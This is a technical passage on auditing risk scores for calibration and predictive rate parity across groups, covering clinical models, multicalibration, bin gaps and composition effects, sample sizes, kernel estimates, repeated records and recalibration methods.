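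In other models, removing race has barely reduced accuracy. According to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, race-neutral lung equations predicted respiratory disease and death about as accurately as race-specific ones. A 2021 version of the birth calculator replaced race with clinical factors such as chronic hypertension and performed equally well. These comparisons of accuracy do not show whether calibration changed within groups, as the breast cancer model illustrates.

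The evidence on PREVENT is mixed. *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* (2025) compared PREVENT with the older Pooled Cohort Equations in 298,276 patients. The calibration slope, which measures how much observed risk rises as predicted risk rises, should be 1. It was close to 1 for PREVENT in all racial and ethnic groups and significantly lower for the older equations, which substantially overestimated risk in every group. However, the comparison doesn't show that dropping race improved calibration, because PREVENT also uses newer data and additional inputs such as kidney function.

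*PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander Groups* (2026) found larger differences in another set of patients. It reports a ratio that compares predicted with observed events and equals 1 when they match on average. The ratio was 0.84 for white patients and 1.18 for Asian patients, so the average errors were in opposite directions. Among Asian patients, it ranged from 1.04 for those of Southeast Asian origin to 1.39 for those of Korean origin. A model with a single "Asian" category could have corrected the average error for Asian patients without correcting the differences between these subgroups.

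How much race adds to a model depends on the model's other predictors. In the study of people who use cocaine or methamphetamine, 35.9% of Black patients and 20.7% of white patients had a cardiovascular event within three years. Yet the study estimates that removing race would lower a typical Black patient's predicted risk by only about 3 percentage points. That estimate is slightly high, since the reported odds ratio of 1.12 can shift a probability by at most 2.8 points. The other predictors already accounted for most of the difference between the groups.

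Good calibration is also weak evidence of fairness if the recorded outcome is suspect. In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 376,211 emergency visits to a Boston hospital. Calibration was generally good in every racial group, whether or not the models used race. But adding race lowered the predictions for Black and Hispanic patients, and the share of admitted patients the model identified fell from 54% to 43% for Black patients and from 49% to 39% for Hispanic patients. The outcome is a past decision to admit someone, so if staff admitted some patients less readily than their condition warranted, a well-calibrated score would reproduce that. Licoppe and colleagues recommend leaving race out unless researchers have first evaluated its effect.

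The breast cancer and emergency studies reach opposite recommendations partly because a cancer diagnosis is a better record of medical need than an admission. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, suggest judging each tool by the decisions it changes and how much patients gain from those changes. A more accurate risk estimate does little for a patient whose treatment stays the same. They find that using race may bring a larger benefit when care is rationed, and they weigh this against the danger of encouraging a racialised view of medicine. Their analysis assumes that the models with race are accurate, which a hospital would have to check for itself.

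### Multicalibration

As with the Korean patients, calibration for broad groups can hide errors in narrower ones. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires calibration in every group in a chosen collection. The groups may overlap, but the features must be able to identify them. For every group C in the collection and every score s, the outcome rate P(Y=1 | S=s, C) must be within a small tolerance α of s. Any two groups in the collection therefore have outcome rates within 2α of each other at each score they share, which is approximate predictive rate parity.

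In the earlier example with race and gender, the score of 0.5 is calibrated for each race and each gender but not for their combinations. If the collection includes the combinations, the remedy is to raise the score to 0.7 for Black women and white men and lower it to 0.3 for Black men and white women.

An algorithm can search for such failures and correct them one at a time. Correcting the scores for one group may disturb calibration in an overlapping group, but with suitable steps each correction reduces the expected square loss. The loss cannot fall below zero, so the process must end. Liu and colleagues point out that ordinary training often achieves calibration for particular groups without this extra work, but they do not claim that it does so for arbitrarily complex groups.

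The collection cannot include every possible group, because if each person counted as a group, the score would have to be almost exactly 0 or 1 for everyone. In practice, the groups have to be simple enough to search through and large enough to estimate their outcome rates.

### Adding calibrated scores together

Large online platforms often predict several outcomes for each post, such as whether a user will like it or comment on it, and rank posts by a weighted sum of the predicted scores. DiCiccio and colleagues show that this sum can be miscalibrated even if each score is calibrated.

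Suppose two groups of authors each write 400 posts. Every post gets one score for likes and one for comments, each either 0.4 or 0.6, and each group has 100 posts at each of the four combinations. The composite score is the average of the two scores and is meant to predict the average of the like rate and the comment rate.

| Like score | Comment score | Composite | Likes, group A | Likes, group B | Comments, each group | Average rate, group A | Average rate, group B |
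|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 40 | 30 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 60 | 70 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

Each score is calibrated within both groups. In group B, for example, the 200 posts with a like score of 0.4 receive 30 + 50 = 80 likes, or 40%. But a composite of 0.6 corresponds to an average rate of 0.60 in group A and 0.65 in group B, so the composite has neither calibration within groups nor parity. This happens because the comment score also helps to predict likes in group B. Calibrating the like score alone averages over the comment scores and so misses this effect, while grouping posts by the composite separates out those for which both scores are high.

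A stricter condition prevents the problem by requiring each outcome's expected value, given all the scores together, to equal that outcome's score. DiCiccio and colleagues achieve this by replacing each score with the outcome rate for that combination of scores in that group. In group B, the like scores become 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7, and the composite then matches the average rate in every row. The result holds for any weights, which is useful because platforms often choose the weights later, through experiments. However, the method requires estimating a rate for every combination of scores in every group, and the data needed grow quickly with the number of scores.

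## Approximating the criterion with score bins

Predictive rate parity compares people with exactly the same score, but a continuous score rarely repeats. If a model reports probabilities to six decimal places and spreads them evenly, a dataset of 10,000 people will contain about 50 pairs with matching scores. At most values, a group has one member or none, and one person's outcome rate is either 0 or 1. Tygert (2021), in *A graphical method of cumulative differences between two subpopulations*, treats this as the common case in practice. Auditors therefore usually pool nearby scores into bins and compare the groups' outcome rates in each bin.

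Pooling assumes that outcome rates change gradually with the score. Suppose that everyone scores close to 0.5 and half of them have the outcome. Each person may have had a 50% chance, or the rate may be 0 at some exact scores and 1 at others, in a very fine pattern that differs between the groups. With one person per score, both possibilities produce the same kind of data, although parity holds in the first and fails badly in the second. Chatterjee and Barber (2026) state the corresponding result for calibration in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*. If the scores cover an interval around 0.5, then for any method of estimating the mean squared calibration error, there are cases where the average estimate is wrong by at least 0.125, however much data is used.

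### Computing the bin gaps

An audit with bins has five steps:

1. Choose the bins before looking at the outcomes, and use the same boundaries for both groups.
2. In each bin, divide the number of group A members with the outcome by the number of group A members. This is the group's rate, r_A. Do the same for group B to get r_B.
3. Subtract to get the bin gap, r_B − r_A.
4. Attach an interval, (r_B − r_A) ± z × √( r_A(1 − r_A)/n_A + r_B(1 − r_B)/n_B ), where n_A and n_B are the numbers of people in the bin.
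5. Summarise the bins by the largest gap or by a weighted average.

For one bin, z = 1.96 gives a 95% interval. The chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of bins, reaching 40% for ten independent bins. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% false-alarm rate by the number of bins tested, which raises z. The invented audit below tests four bins, so z is 2.50.

| Score bin | Group A: with outcome / people | Group B: with outcome / people | Bin gap | Corrected interval |
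|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 48 / 400 (12%) | 14 / 100 (14%) | 0.02 | −0.08 to 0.12 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 87 / 300 (29%) | 64 / 200 (32%) | 0.03 | −0.08 to 0.14 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 90 / 200 (45%) | 110 / 200 (55%) | 0.10 | −0.02 to 0.22 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 67 / 100 (67%) | 213 / 300 (71%) | 0.04 | −0.09 to 0.17 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 17 / 20 (85%) | 176 / 200 (88%) | untested | |

The top bin has too few members of group A for a useful comparison. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) require at least 100 people from each group, ten expected cases with the outcome and ten without. They calculate the expected cases from the predictions, so the observed outcomes cannot influence which comparisons they run. They report groupings that fail the rule as untested and never merge them to get a result.

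The gap of 0.10 in the middle bin would be barely significant on its own, since its uncorrected interval runs from 0.002 to 0.198. After correction, every interval includes zero.

The largest gap is 0.10, and the average absolute gap over the four tested bins, weighted by the number of people in each, is 0.045. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) uses a different summary that keeps the sign of each gap and gives more weight to scores where both groups are well represented. Rescaled into an average, it is 0.049 here with a standard error of 0.023, so it is about two standard errors from zero even though no single bin passes the corrected test. A signed average can combine weak evidence in this way when the gaps all point in the same direction, but gaps in opposite directions can cancel and bring it to zero despite large violations.

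The choice of weights can also change how models compare. Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann (2024), in *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores*, compared the average absolute gap between men and women for two models that predict high income. Weighting by the distribution of people's scores gave an average of 0.052 for a logistic regression and 0.050 for a model built from decision trees. Weighting every part of the score range equally gave 0.105 and 0.138. The tree model therefore looked very slightly better under the first weighting and clearly worse under the second. Weighting by people suits a question about how many are affected, while equal weights give more influence to rare scores, where estimates are noisier.

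Some audits instead compare the groups' calibration errors, which can miss a violation completely. In the earlier example, where the groups have outcome rates of 40% and 60% at a score of 0.5, both have a calibration error of 0.10.

### Native bins and imposed bins

Some risk scores already come in bins. COMPAS gives whole numbers from 1 to 10 and the PSA from 1 to 6, so an auditor can compare the groups at each value without pooling scores. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, every scoring rule sorts people into bins and gives everyone in a bin the same score.

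With native bins, the bin gap in the population is exactly the difference between the outcome curves at that score, and the only uncertainty comes from the limited number of people. When an auditor bins a finer score, people in the same bin have different scores, and the decision-maker can see those differences. For example, a lender might treat people who score 0.41 and 0.59 very differently, even though they share a bin in the table.

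The same bin boundaries can be part of the score for one purpose and imposed on it for another. If a lender charges one interest rate for all credit scores from 700 to 719, that band is the relevant score for pricing, even though the credit bureau's score is finer. A yes-or-no decision is the extreme case, a score with only two bins, and has its own problems.

### What a bin gap consists of

In a given bin, let w_g(s) be the share of group g's members who score s. The group's rate is the average of its outcome curve, r_g = Σₛ w_g(s) f_g(s). Adding and subtracting Σₛ w_A(s) f_B(s) splits the bin gap into two terms:

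r_B − r_A = Σₛ w_A(s) [f_B(s) − f_A(s)] + Σₛ [w_B(s) − w_A(s)] f_B(s)

The first term, the curve term, is the average difference between the groups' outcome rates at the same score. Under predictive rate parity, this difference must be zero. The composition term depends on how each group's scores are distributed within the bin, which the criterion does not restrict.

#### A false alarm

Suppose a score is perfectly calibrated within both groups. In the bin from 0.4 to 0.6, 80% of group A's members score 0.42 and 20% score 0.58, while group B has the reverse.

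| | Share at 0.42 | Share at 0.58 | Outcome rate in the bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 0.42 + 0.2 × 0.58 = 0.452 |
| Group B | 20% | 80% | 0.2 × 0.42 + 0.8 × 0.58 = 0.548 |

The bin gap is 0.096, although people with the same score have the same outcome rate in both groups, so the curve term is zero and the whole gap comes from composition. More data would only make the auditor more confident in the mistake. With 2,000 people per group in the bin, the gap would be about six standard errors from zero, and the auditor would be nearly certain of a violation that does not exist. Splitting the bin at 0.5 removes the gap.

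Real distributions are usually smoother than this, but the scores of groups with different base rates often skew in opposite directions within a bin. If group A is twice as dense at 0.4 as at 0.6, declining steadily in between, and group B is the mirror image, a calibrated score has a bin gap of about 0.02. In the audit above, group A's density falls as scores rise while group B's increases, so composition could account for a good part of the signed average of 0.049.

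#### A masked violation

Now suppose that half of each group's members in the bin score 0.45 and the other half score 0.55, but the outcome curves cross.

| | Outcome rate at 0.45 | Outcome rate at 0.55 | Outcome rate in the bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Group B | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

The bin gap is zero even though the groups differ by 10 percentage points at both scores. This could happen when the score is more informative about group A than about group B, which makes group A's curve steeper.

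Composition can also hide a violation when the curves don't cross. If group A's outcome rate in the false alarm example were instead 0.096 higher than the score at every score, both groups would have a rate of 0.548 in the bin. The curve term of −0.096 and the composition term of +0.096 would cancel, so an auditor comparing the two rates would find no difference.

#### Separating the two terms

Comparing the groups' average scores within the bin is a simple check for composition. If the score is meant to be a probability, an auditor can subtract each group's average score from its outcome rate before comparing the groups. In the false alarm, this gives 0.452 − 0.452 for group A and 0.548 − 0.548 for group B, so the gap disappears. In the last example, it correctly recovers a difference of 0.096. The subtraction doesn't change the comparison for the crossing curves, where the average scores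 are already equal. It overcorrects if the shared outcome curve rises more slowly than the score, and undercorrects if the curve rises more quickly. It would be meaningless on a scale such as the PSA's, where scores are not probabilities.

Modenesi and colleagues use this adjusted difference, with the sign reversed, but they group people by features that predict the outcome instead of by score. They tested the method on synthetic data from a well-known health-care algorithm, after converting its score into a prediction of chronic illness. The average error over everyone was too small to detect, but the score underpredicted illness in one group that held a third of the records. Black patients were over-represented in that group, and the error differed between Black and white patients within it. Correcting the prediction for that group as a whole would address the underprediction but not the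 difference between Black and white patients.

Economists have long used the same kind of split to study wage gaps, under the name Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition. Its weakness is that the choice of reference group is arbitrary. The formula above averages the curve difference over group A's scores, but it could equally use group B's:

r_B − r_A = Σₛ w_B(s) [f_B(s) − f_A(s)] + Σₛ [w_B(s) − w_A(s)] f_A(s)

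If the curves cross, the curve term may have opposite signs under the two groups' weights. For example, if group B's outcome rate in the false alarm example were 0.05 lower than group A's at a score of 0.42 and 0.05 higher at 0.58, the curve term would be −0.03 with group A's weights and +0.03 with group B's.

In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) looked for such reversals in 139 subsets of data on deaths among men and women in intensive care. With linear regression, at least one of the two terms changed sign in 27 subsets, though the reversal was statistically significant at the 5% level in only two. With a large pretrained model, there were reversals in 76 subsets, 19 of them significant, so a more flexible model didn't solve the problem. They recommend always reporting both versions. Reversals should matter less inside a narrow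 score bin, because the score is the only variable and the groups can't differ much on it.

If the outcome curves are identical, the curve term is zero whichever group is the reference. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a basic requirement and shows that two popular machine-learning methods for breaking a gap down further violate it. The direct formula meets the requirement, but it needs each group's outcome curve inside the bin, and an auditor who could estimate those curves well would have little need for the bin.

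### How large a false gap can be

The composition term has a limit that helps an auditor judge whether a gap could be a false alarm. Suppose the score has exact parity, and let c(s) be the shared outcome curve. The bin gap is then

r_B − r_A = Σₛ [w_B(s) − w_A(s)] c(s).

Each group's shares add up to 1, so the differences w_B(s) − w_A(s) add up to zero. If the positive differences total d, the negative ones total −d. This d is the total variation distance between the groups' score distributions in the bin, ½ Σₛ |w_B(s) − w_A(s)|. It is the share of one group that would have to move to other scores for the distributions to match.

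The gap is largest when all the positive differences fall where c is highest and all the negative ones fall where it is lowest. Hence

|r_B − r_A| ≤ d × (c_max − c_min),

where c_max and c_min are the highest and lowest values of the shared curve in the bin. In the false alarm, d is 0.6 and the curve runs from 0.42 to 0.58, so the bound is 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.096. The gap reaches it exactly. In the smoother version, d is 1/6 and the curve covers the full 0.2, so the bound is 0.033 and the actual gap is 0.022.

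For a calibrated score, the range of the curve within a bin cannot exceed the bin's width, and d cannot exceed 1. So, apart from sampling error, composition alone cannot produce a gap of 0.15 in a bin 0.1 wide. If the score has parity but not calibration, composition alone could produce such a gap, because the outcome rate could rise steeply within the bin.

A similar argument covers masked violations. Each group's rate in the bin is an average of its curve, so it lies between the curve's lowest and highest values there. If group A's curve varies by at most R_A within the bin and group B's by at most R_B, then at any score in the bin that both groups share, the difference between the curves is within R_A + R_B of the bin gap. Neither kind of mistake can be large when both curves are nearly flat across the bin. Curves are nearly flat across narrow bins, but these hold fewer people.

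### How many people a bin needs

The middle bin of the audit had 200 people from each group and rates near 0.5. The standard error of the gap is about √(0.25/200 + 0.25/200) = 0.05. With ten such bins, the Bonferroni correction raises z to 2.81, so only observed gaps of at least about 0.14 count as significant. The test would detect a true gap of 0.14 only half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the true gap would have to be about 0.18.

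An audit of that size already needs 2,000 people from each group. An audit with the same 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.05 in any given bin would need about 2,660 people from each group in every bin. Halving the detectable gap requires four times as many people.

Sample sizes that are large enough to check calibration are too small to compare two groups with the same precision. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) reports that reliably detecting a calibration error of 10% takes at least 500 cases and detecting an error of 2% takes 10,000. Comparing two groups takes four times as many people in total, because it requires estimating two rates, each from half the people, whereas a calibration check compares one observed rate with a known score.

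The smaller group in a bin limits how precisely the two groups' outcome rates can be compared. With 2,000 members of group A and 50 of group B, and rates near 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 0.072. Adding more people from group A cannot bring it below 0.071. Even a bin that just meets the minimum of 100 people per group has a standard error of 0.07, so meeting the minimum doesn't make a comparison precise. These calculations assume that people's outcomes are independent, an assumption that fails when one person or one hospital supplies many records.

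Noise also inflates the average absolute gap, because positive and negative errors don't cancel once the auditor drops their signs. Under exact parity, the expected absolute gap in a bin is about 0.8 times the gap's standard error, so bins with a standard error of 0.05 would show an average gap of 0.04.

Becker and colleagues found an average absolute gap of 0.034 between Black and white defendants across the ten COMPAS scores. If the defendants in Chouldechova's Broward County data were spread evenly over the scores, chance alone would produce an average gap of roughly 0.03. In a permutation test, Becker and colleagues shuffled the group labels many times, and about 30% of the shuffles gave a gap at least as large as the observed one (p = 0.30). The COMPAS gap is therefore well within what chance would produce.

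An average gap is hard to interpret without knowing how large a gap chance would produce in the same bins. A credit model in the same paper had an average gap of 0.29 between men and women, but the dataset had only 1,000 borrowers and the gap was not statistically significant (permutation test, p = 0.35). The income models were trained on a dataset of 32,561 people, and their gaps of about 0.05 were significant at the 1% level.

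### Choosing the number and placement of bins

Using more bins reduces the error from pooling different scores but increases the noise. Tygert shows both problems in one simulated dataset, where the difference between the groups jumps at high scores. Ten bins smoothed over the jumps, while fifty showed some sign of them but were too noisy at low scores.

Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, derives a maximum number of bins for a related problem, testing whether a model's predicted distributions for a continuous outcome are calibrated. For n cases, a calibration error ε and a total error risk R, the maximum is

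N_max = n²ε⁴ / (8 [Φ⁻¹(1 − R/2)]²), rounded down,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and R adds the chance of a false alarm to the chance of missing a real error. In an example with 5,000 cases, an error of 0.127 and a risk of 0.1, the maximum is 303 bins, or about 16 cases per bin. That would be hopeless for judging bins one at a time. It works because the test pools the evidence from every bin into a single verdict, so it can detect that something is wrong without showing where. The formula does not carry over directly to bin gaps between groups, but the way it scales is instructive. Looking for an error half as large cuts the permitted number of bins by a factor of 16.

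Auditors usually use either equal-width bins, which divide the score range into intervals of the same length, or equal-count bins (also called equal-mass bins), which each hold roughly the same number of people.

Equal-width bins are easy to read, and for a calibrated score their width limits the false gap, but they fail when scores cluster. The one-year rates of advanced breast cancer discussed earlier were below 0.1%, so with ten equal-width bins nearly every woman would be in the lowest. Equal-count bins would spread the women out, but the top bin might cover a very wide range of risk, which could allow large composition effects where decisions are most likely to change.

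Even when bins have equal counts overall, a minority group may have hundreds of members in one bin and a handful in the next. Tygert notes that equal-count bins can adapt to each group separately, and *Cumulative differences between subpopulations versus body mass index* (2024) describes separate bins as the more usual choice. Separate bins work for a graph, because each point is plotted at its own average score, but not for subtracting one group's rate from the other's, because bins with the same number may cover different scores in each group.

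Most evidence on how much the binning method matters comes from calibration error. According to the same review of calibration metrics, equal-count bins gave less biased estimates than equal-width bins as samples grew. *KAISEN* (2026) compared the two methods on 1,248 group-level estimates from clinical risk models, using ten bins. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.96, though individual values could shift by about 0.01. The error in the worst bin averaged 0.341, roughly five times the ordinary calibration error. Part of that gap is probably noise, because taking the maximum of several estimates tends to overstate the error.

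The two methods agree less when scores are concentrated on a few values. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) asked language models to state their confidence from 0 to 100, and the answers clustered on a few numbers. The two methods gave calibration errors that differed by up to 0.037 for identical predictions. When the models used a scale from 0 to 20, the difference was typically below 0.01.

Ties can even create a measured difference in calibration between groups. If 300 people share a score and each bin must hold 200, an equal-count method has to split them between bins, perhaps by their order in the file. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026), an audit of software that detects faked videos, first found significant differences in calibration between groups. After a correction for ties, every group's measured error fell by a factor of two to four, and none of the differences remained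 significant. The problem was worst for small groups. Keeping everyone with the same score in the same bin avoids it, but makes the bins slightly unequal in size.

An auditor can repeat the analysis with different bin boundaries and see whether the gaps persist. Gaps that arise only because the groups' scores are distributed differently within bins should shrink as the bins get narrower, while a real difference between the curves should remain. The auditor can also replace fixed bins with kernel estimates, which average outcomes over nearby scores and give closer scores more weight.

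### Why binned calibration error comes out too low

The usual binned calibration error compares the average outcome in each bin with the average score. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that this error, measured in the population rather than a sample, never exceeds the true calibration error, because the square of an average error is at most the average of the squared errors. If the score is too high for some people in a bin and too low for others, the errors cancel in the average.

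If a score s is spread uniformly between 0 and 1 and the outcome rate at s is 1 − s, the score ranks people exactly backwards. The true mean squared error is the average of (s − (1 − s))² = (2s − 1)², which is 1/3. With a single bin, however, the binned error is zero, because the average score and the average outcome are both 1/2.

Another version, sometimes called label-binned, compares each person's own score with the outcome rate in the bin. For the backwards score, it gives the average of (s − 1/2)², which is 1/12. That is better than zero but still a quarter of the true value. For a perfectly calibrated uniform score, it also gives 1/12, although the true error is zero. This version can therefore err in either direction. (The appendix of DiCiccio and colleagues describes both cases as overestimates, but the backwards score is an underestimate.)

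Binning can understate the true error no matter how many bins are used. For any fixed set of bins and any continuous score that takes each value once, Kumar and colleagues construct a case in which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. In their practical example, an image classifier's calibration error measured about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice as large.

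In a finite sample, by contrast, noise raises the estimated error. Chatterjee and Barber calculate that, for a perfectly calibrated uniform score with K equal-width bins and n people, the expected estimate of the squared error is almost exactly K/(6n) when the bins are well filled. For 1,000 people, that is 0.0017 with ten bins and 0.017 with 100, equivalent to typical errors of about 0.04 and 0.13, although the score has no calibration error. A measured error that rises with the number of bins may therefore reflect finer resolution, more noise or both. Chatterjee and Barber propose sorting people by score and multiplying the prediction errors of neighbours. Neighbours have nearly the same score but independent chance errors, so the chance errors average out across the products while shared miscalibration remains.

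In the population, binned calibration error can only understate the true calibration error, but bin gaps can also overstate the difference between groups. A calibration check compares each group's outcomes with that group's own average score, which accounts for where its scores fall within the bin. A bin gap compares the two groups' outcomes directly, without adjusting for differences in their scores within the bin. If both groups have the same score distribution within each bin, the composition term vanishes and binning can only understate the average absolute difference between the curves. Otherwise it can also overstate the difference, as in the false alarm, where the binned calibration error is zero for both groups but the bin gap is 0.096.

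## Testing a score and correcting it

### Outcome curves without fixed bins

A bin counts everyone inside it equally and ignores everyone just outside. A kernel estimate replaces that hard edge with weights that fall as people's scores get further from the score of interest. DiCiccio and colleagues use a standard version from the 1960s, the Nadaraya–Watson estimator:

f̂_g(s) = Σᵢ Yᵢ K((Sᵢ − s)/h) / Σᵢ K((Sᵢ − s)/h)

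Both sums run over the members of group g. The kernel K turns distance into weight, and the bandwidth h sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The estimate is the total weight of the people with the outcome divided by the total weight of everyone. The Gaussian kernel, K(x) = exp(−x²/2), is a common choice.

Suppose an auditor wants to estimate the outcome rate at a score of 0.50 and sets h to 0.05. Someone who scores 0.50 gets a weight of 1, someone who scores 0.45 gets 0.61, and someone who scores 0.60 gets 0.14. If these are the only three people, and the outcome occurs for the first and third, the estimate is (1 + 0.14) / (1 + 0.61 + 0.14) = 0.65.

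The bandwidth, h, has the same effect as bin width. With a Gaussian kernel, the estimate is about as noisy as the rate in a bin 3.5h wide, so smoothing does not add data. A wide bandwidth also brings back the composition problem. In the earlier false alarm, where everyone in the bin scores either 0.42 or 0.58, the true gap at 0.42 is zero. With h = 0.1, the kernel estimates at 0.42 are 0.43 for group A and 0.50 for group B, a false gap of 0.07. With h = 0.05, the false gap is less than 0.004. At 0.50, which nobody scores, every bandwidth gives the full false gap of 0.096, because 0.42 and 0.58 are equally far away. An auditor should therefore compare the curves only at scores that members of both groups receive.

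For the estimate to converge on the true curve, h has to shrink as the data grow, but slowly enough that the number of people within reach keeps rising. The main theorem of DiCiccio and colleagues makes h proportional to M^(−1/(2d+1)), where M is the number of people and d measures how smooth the outcome curve and the score distribution are. The error f̂_g(s) − f_g(s), multiplied by √(Mh), then approaches a normal distribution centred on zero. (The paper's appendix gives M^(−4/5) instead, which is probably a slip. When d = 2, that is the rate at which the mean squared error shrinks, not the bandwidth.)

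The theorem's conditions allow a Gaussian kernel only with d = 1, which makes the bandwidth h proportional to M^(−1/3). Having eight times as many people then halves both the bandwidth and the standard error. A fixed bin needs only four times as many people to halve its standard error, but more data never remove its bias. The theorem gives the rate for h but not the constant, so it is worth checking whether a result holds at half and double the chosen bandwidth.

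### Testing for equality

The test compares the two estimated curves at a handful of scores, which the auditor should pick before seeing the outcomes. At each one, the auditor divides the difference by its standard error:

z = (f̂_B(s) − f̂_A(s)) / √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

The Bonferroni correction is the same as for bins, except that it uses the number of scores tested instead of the number of bins. One significant difference is enough to reject parity.

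Testing only at chosen scores can miss a gap between them. Testing at more scores makes the threshold for each test stricter, even though neighbouring estimates draw on many of the same people. Modenesi and colleagues, who compare many subsets of people at once, use a bootstrap to estimate how large the biggest difference would be by chance. This accounts for correlation between the estimates, so it can be less strict than Bonferroni. There are also more powerful tests of whether two whole curves are equal, but DiCiccio and colleagues note that these would need adapting to data with repeated observations.

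A significant result does not show how large the violation is across the score range, or which group it favours. Becker and colleagues split the average gap into the part where one group has the higher rate and the part where the other does. They also warn that a company could manipulate an average that gives equal weight to every part of the scale. It could stretch the parts where the groups' rates are similar and squeeze the parts where they differ, lowering the average gap without changing anyone's rank. Weighting by the number of people at each score prevents this.

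### When one person supplies many records

One person may supply hundreds of records on a social network or in a hospital. Those records tend to resemble each other, so they are not independent, as the usual standard errors require. Repeated records from the same person can also change the quantity the auditor is estimating.

Suppose 100 people take a medical test once and score 0.6, and 66 of them have the disease. Ten other people, who can afford frequent check-ups, each take the test ten times and score 0.6 every time, but none of them has the disease. The outcome rate is 33% if we count records (66 of 200) and 60% if we count people (66 of 110). A patient would expect a score of 0.6 to mean the rate among people. If frequent testers are more common in one group, counting records could make a fair test look biased.

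DiCiccio and colleagues therefore divide each record's weight by n_m, the number of records from person m:

f̂_g(s) = [Σₘ (1/n_m) Σᵢ Yₘᵢ K((Sₘᵢ − s)/h)] / [Σₘ (1/n_m) Σᵢ K((Sₘᵢ − s)/h)]

This estimates how often the outcome occurs among records with score s when one picks a person at random from the group and then one of that person's records at random. The standard error treats people, not records, as the independent units.

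Counting every record equally, rather than every person, can make a disparity appear to run the other way. DiCiccio and colleagues showed this in a simulation that began with 50,000 records for each of two groups. The groups had the same distribution of scores, but group 1's outcome curve was slightly below group 2's. The researchers then added ten people to group 1, one at each tenth of its score distribution, with 1,000 records each. These people's expected outcomes were higher by 0.7 times their score. Group 1's estimated curve was mostly above group 2's when every record counted equally, but below it when each person counted once.

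The ten newcomers were 0.02% of the people in group 1 but supplied a sixth of its records. Modenesi and colleagues use a formula that shows how little such data can be worth. They apply it to hospitals, but it works equally well for people:

effective number = (Σₘ n_m)² / Σₘ n_m²

For group 1, the effective number is 60,000² / (50,000 + 10 × 1,000²), or about 360. If each person's records were alike, the 60,000 records would be no more informative than 360 independent ones. When auditing across hospitals, Modenesi and colleagues require that every comparison have an effective number of at least ten and that no hospital supply more than 20% of the records.

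Counting each person once is not always right. A lender decides on each application separately and makes or loses money on each one, so the argument that unequal outcome rates give a decision-maker a reason to treat groups differently concerns the rate per application. DiCiccio and colleagues recommend the per-person version but also give a per-record estimator, which drops the division by n_m. Its standard error still has to account for repeated records from the same person.

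A second simulation compared the kernel method with the usual calibration error, using 15 bins with equal numbers of records, and with a newer variant that does not fix the number of bins. Some people had several records, and those with more records had higher and better-calibrated scores. The kernel estimate was much closer to the true calibration error than the other two. When the records were independent, all three methods did about equally well, and their bias was close to zero with 500 records. This suggests that the kernel's advantage came mostly from the weighting, and that a binned estimate that counted each person once might have closed much of the gap. The comparison covered only calibration error, not the difference between groups.

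### Four ways to recalibrate

If a score fails the test, group recalibration replaces each person's score with the estimated outcome rate for people in the same group with that score, f̂_g(S). If the estimates matched the true rates, the recalibrated score would have the smallest expected squared error of any rule that uses only score and group, so recalibration would not reduce accuracy by that measure. The actual result depends on how accurate the estimates are.

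**Bin averages** replace each person's score with the outcome rate for their group in that bin. In the invented audit from the previous section, group A members who scored between 0.4 and 0.6 would get 0.45, and group B members 0.55. This method assumes that the curve is flat within each bin. It erases the order of people who share a bin, and it makes corrected scores jump at the boundaries. In group A, the corrected score would jump from 0.29 to 0.45 at an original score of 0.4. A single bin would give everyone their group's base rate, while very narrow bins would produce many rates of exactly 0 or 1.

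The same example shows the danger of correcting noise. The gap between 0.45 and 0.55 was not significant after the adjustment for multiple tests. If the true rate was 50% in both groups, recalibration would give different scores to people with the same risk and could create a violation where there was none. The recalibrated score therefore needs a new test on people whose outcomes were not used in the recalibration.

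**Isotonic regression** finds the curve that best fits the outcomes among those that never fall as the score rises. If the outcome rates at three successive scores are 30%, 50% and 40%, with equal numbers of people at each, it merges the last two and returns 30%, 45% and 45%. It needs no bins and works for any rising curve, but it cannot represent a falling one. If the rate of missed court dates among Native American people in Pennington County fell steadily from the lowest score to the highest, isotonic regression would give all of them a corrected score of 42%, the group's base rate.

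**Platt scaling** fits a logistic curve to each group:

f̂_g(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(β₀ + β₁s))

A logistic fit has only two parameters per group, which makes it the best of the four methods when data are scarce. Its slope can take either sign, so it can follow a steady decline, but not a curve that rises and then falls. It can also make a calibrated score less accurate. If such a score is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best logistic fit moves 0 to 0.07 and 0.2 to 0.17. Using the log odds of the score as the input avoids this error, because the fit can then leave a calibrated score unchanged.

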